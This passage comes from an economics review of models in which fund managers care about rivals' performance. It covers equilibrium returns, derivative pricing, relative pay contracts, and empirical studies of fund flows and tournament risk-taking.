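| 0.5 | 2.5% | 1.88, 2.5, 3.13 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | −0.0625 |
| 1.5 | −2.5% | 3.13, 2.5, 1.88 | −0.125 |

Competition can no longer raise the managers' total holdings, because they cannot hold more stock than exists. Instead, it lowers the reward for holding the stock. The client with δ = 2 again loses the entire benefit at θ = 0.5, this time because the return halves while the position stays the same. If the company's prospects are unchanged, a lower required return means a higher share price today, so the clients' loss is a gain for whoever sold the stock to the funds.

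An equilibrium also exists when θ = 1. With a fixed positive drift there was none, because managers who cared only about the gap kept buying more. Here the excess return falls to zero, the managers become indifferent to how much stock they all hold, and the supply determines the amount. Fujii proves that there is exactly one market-clearing equilibrium for every average weight, including weights above 1. At those weights, managers mind their rivals' gains more than they value their own, and they hold stock that loses money on average.

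Keen competition thus raises the expected return on stock in Bäuerle and Göll's model with a positive α, but lowers it in Fujii's model. Fujii's result has the better foundation, because Fujii derives the return from the managers' demand, whereas α is an assumption. However, Fujii's model does assume that the supply of stock does not react to the higher price.

### When the managers trade with each other

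*Equilibrium pricing under relative performance concerns* studies a derivative whose payoff depends on the temperature. One manager's income is higher in warm weather and the other's in cold weather, so they can use the derivative to insure each other. Every fund can hold the same stock at once, but a contract between two managers requires one of them to be the seller. The stock's price is given, while the derivative's price adjusts until purchases equal sales.

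Relative concerns reduce trade between these two managers. If one buys a contract that the other sells, and the buyer gains 1, the seller loses 1, so the buyer's relative wealth rises by 1 + θ. At given prices, a manager therefore needs only 1/(1 + θ) times as many contracts to get a given exposure. That is 80% as many at θ = 0.25, the weight in most of the paper's simulations, and half as many at θ = 1.

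The price moves in favour of whichever side becomes more concerned. If the buyer does, demand falls and the derivative gets cheaper, and if the seller does, supply falls and it gets more expensive. As a result, the managers share the weather risk less well.

Each manager's measured risk falls when that manager's own weight rises and increases when the rival's weight rises. The paper infers that if the managers played the game repeatedly, both would become more competitive, until their weights approached 1 and their stock positions grew without limit. None of the risk measures would reveal this danger. The incentive appears only after someone introduces the derivative, which is meant to reduce risk, because without it the minimised risks do not depend on the weights.

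One step in this argument is weak, because a manager who becomes more competitive also starts to measure risk differently, so the lower figure need not mean that the manager is better off by the old standard. The explosion also depends on the assumption that the managers' orders don't affect the stock price, as the paper acknowledges. If the market for the stock also had to clear, the more likely outcome would be a lower return on the stock.

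### Better prices from bolder managers

One possible benefit of extra risk taking is more informative prices. In *Relative Performance Equilibrium in Financial Markets* (Palomino, 1998), a few fund managers have private information and want to beat one another. They choose riskier portfolios than managers who maximise their own performance, and prices then reflect more of what the managers know.

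In a simpler example, two managers know that a stock is worth 1 more than its price, and each unit either of them buys raises the price by 1. A manager who cares only about profit limits purchases to keep the price down. A manager with a relative concern buys more, because a higher price also reduces the rival's profit.

| θ | Purchase by each manager | Share of the mispricing removed | Profit of each fund |
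|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 67% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 80% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 0 |

Other investors get a more accurate price at the expense of the funds' clients. This effect cannot arise in the basic games because all managers in them have the same information.

### Where the competition weight comes from

All these models take θ as given. In practice, θ probably combines at least the manager's contract, the money that new clients bring and the manager's feelings about doing worse than colleagues. There is already a formula for the effect of new clients' money. A manager whose fund grows by α% for each 1% lead behaves as if θ = α/(1 + α).

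Contract theory gives a reason for the first. Suppose employees' results depend on effort, which the employer cannot see, and on luck, part of which they share. The employer can remove some of the luck by paying for an employee's result minus a multiple of the colleagues' average. With n colleagues and a correlation ρ between any two people's luck, the best multiple is

nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

It is 0.78 for two colleagues and a correlation of 0.64, and it approaches 1 in a large group. Such a contract would give a fund manager a high competition weight even if the manager did not care about rivals.

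DeMarzo and Kaniel (2016), in *Relative Pay for Non-Relative Performance*, model employees who compare their pay with their colleagues'. Each employee's utility depends on a rescaled version of their own pay minus ψ times their colleagues' average pay. An employer who ignored this would benchmark them twice, once through the contract and once through their own pay comparisons. A single employer who can commit to a public contract corrects for this by reducing the benchmark in the contract. Effort, output and average pay are then the same as if nobody compared pay.

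In the example with two colleagues, the multiple falls from 0.78 to 0.51 when ψ is 0.5. It reaches zero when ψ is 0.78, because the employees then compare themselves with each other enough that the contract doesn't need to benchmark them. At higher values of ψ, the contract rewards them for their colleagues' success. An outsider reading the contract would therefore see no sign of competition in the firm where people compare themselves most.

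With several employers, the correction is incomplete. Each employer ignores how the pay it offers affects people elsewhere, so all of them offer incentives that are too strong. Employees work harder, but pay rises by more than output, so profits fall. DeMarzo and Kaniel call this a "rat race" in *Contracting in Peer Networks* (2021), a later version of the work, and conclude that publishing wages makes it worse.

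The theory does not transfer directly to portfolio games. In DeMarzo and Kaniel's model, employees choose how hard to work, not how much risk to take, and the typical employer and employee are a company board and its chief executive. ψ is also an assumption, just as θ is. But the theory does show that the fund company partly chooses θ. A company that found its managers taking too much risk could change their benchmark, which a model with fixed preferences cannot represent.

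Fund companies and other employers seem to use peer benchmarks differently. DeMarzo and Kaniel summarise a large literature on chief executives, most of which finds that pay rises with the performance of other firms, whereas a benchmark should make it fall. For fund managers, Evans and colleagues found peer benchmarks in about 71% of their sample. As evidence for personal comparisons, DeMarzo and Kaniel cite work by Duchin, Goldberg and Sosyura showing that division managers' pay depends on how a company's other divisions perform, and more so if the managers share social clubs or alumni networks.

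### How clients respond to past performance

The evidence on fund flows is older and clearer. Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, studied 690 US equity funds from 1971 to 1990. Investors put disproportionately more money into the previous year's best performers, but did not withdraw from the worst to the same extent. Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, also estimated a curved relationship between past performance and flows, for US growth funds and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992.

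The curve makes it hard to turn flows into a single competition weight θ that fits both middling and top funds. If a 1% lead brought 0.2% more money to a middling fund and 2% more to a top fund, the formula would give weights of 0.17 and 0.67, respectively.

More recent work examines how clients judge performance. *Ratings-Driven Demand and Systematic Price Fluctuations* (Ben-David, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a change in the star ratings of Morningstar, a company that grades funds. Until June 2002, funds with the same investment style tended to have similar ratings, and clients put large sums into whichever style had done well. Morningstar then balanced the ratings across styles. The flows between styles weakened at once, and so did the swings they had caused in stock prices. The peer group in a rating can therefore affect market prices, but it does so through clients moving their money,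 which the basic games leave out during the trading period.

### Do managers who are behind take more risk?

If clients reward winners more than they punish losers, a manager who is behind in June has little to lose by taking more risk. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested this on 334 growth-oriented US funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that trailed at mid-year raised their volatility over the rest of the year by more than the leaders did. Chevalier and Ellison compared the shares that funds held in September and December, and found that funds changed their risk in the direction that would raise their expected inflows, given the flow curve.

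Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the volatility test with daily returns for 230 funds, and the effect disappeared. He traced the earlier result to a bias in volatilities estimated from monthly returns. Monthly returns also give much less precise estimates, with a standard error of about 35% for five monthly returns, compared with about 7% for the 105 or so daily returns in the same period.

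Later studies suggest that managers' risk taking depends on their job security and pay. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking*, found that trailing managers cut risk when losing their job was the main danger, and raised it when that danger was small. Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan (2019), in *Do Portfolio Manager Contracts Contract Portfolio Management?*, found that managers with performance pay increased risk most when they were close to their benchmark at mid-year, and that this pay incentive affected risk more than competition for client money did.

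In a constant equilibrium, a manager's position does not depend on who is ahead, so a finding that trailing managers gamble would count against the basic exponential and power models. It would favour models with a kink in the reward, such as Basak and Makarov's threshold model. The basic models predict Busse's result, but so does a model in which managers ignore one another, so the result is weak evidence for the basic models.

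Evans, Prado and Zambrana (2020), in *Competition and Cooperation in Mutual Fund Families*, compared fund companies that encourage competition among their managers with those that encourage cooperation. The competitive companies performed better and had more star funds, but their funds also differed more from one another. In the small market, competition instead narrows the gap between the largest and smallest positions, from 2.5 to 2 under exponential utility and from 2.5 to about 1.1 under power utility. Companies that favour competition may hire different people, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of θ. These results still fit prizes for coming first better than they fit a smooth comparison with the average.

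### Testing the models and measuring θ

The predictions that set these games apart from ordinary portfolio theory have had little direct testing:

| Prediction | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Managers have reason to care about peers | Well supported by pay contracts and fund flows |
| A manager's position does not depend on who is ahead | Disputed; the tournament studies disagree |
| Competition multiplies stock holdings by 1/(1 − θ) under exponential utility | Apparently untested |
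| Managers with a risk tolerance above 1 move away from rivals, and those below 1 towards them | Apparently untested; tolerance would need a separate measurement |
| Stronger concern lowers the excess return on stock | Apparently untested |

There also seems to be no published estimate of θ for fund managers. The theoretical papers choose values for illustration. *Equilibrium pricing under relative performance concerns* mostly uses 0.25, Basak and Makarov use 0.9, and Göll draws weights at random between 0 and 1. In the exponential model, the clients' loss varies from minor to disastrous over this range.

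Holdings alone cannot show whether managers care about their rivals' performance. When identical managers trade a common stock, their position depends on their risk tolerance δ and the weight θ they put on rivals only through the ratio δ/(1 − θ). Managers with a tolerance of 2 and a weight of 0.5 hold 5, and so do managers with a tolerance of 4 who ignore their rivals. Funds tend to buy the same stocks at the same time, but that isn't evidence either, since managers who read the same news would do so anyway.

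An outside shock to one fund would distinguish the two explanations. If a regulator forced one fund to sell stock for reasons unrelated to the stock's prospects, managers who ignore rivals would not react, while managers with θ = 0.5 and exponential utility would sell half a unit for every unit by which their rivals' average fell. Under power utility the reaction would be θ(1 − δ) per unit, which is zero for a log investor, even one who cares a great deal about rivals. A researcher would then need another source of information about δ. Data on hedges could in principle provide it, because in the derivative model risk tolerance and competition weight affect hedging differently when managers have outside income to protect.
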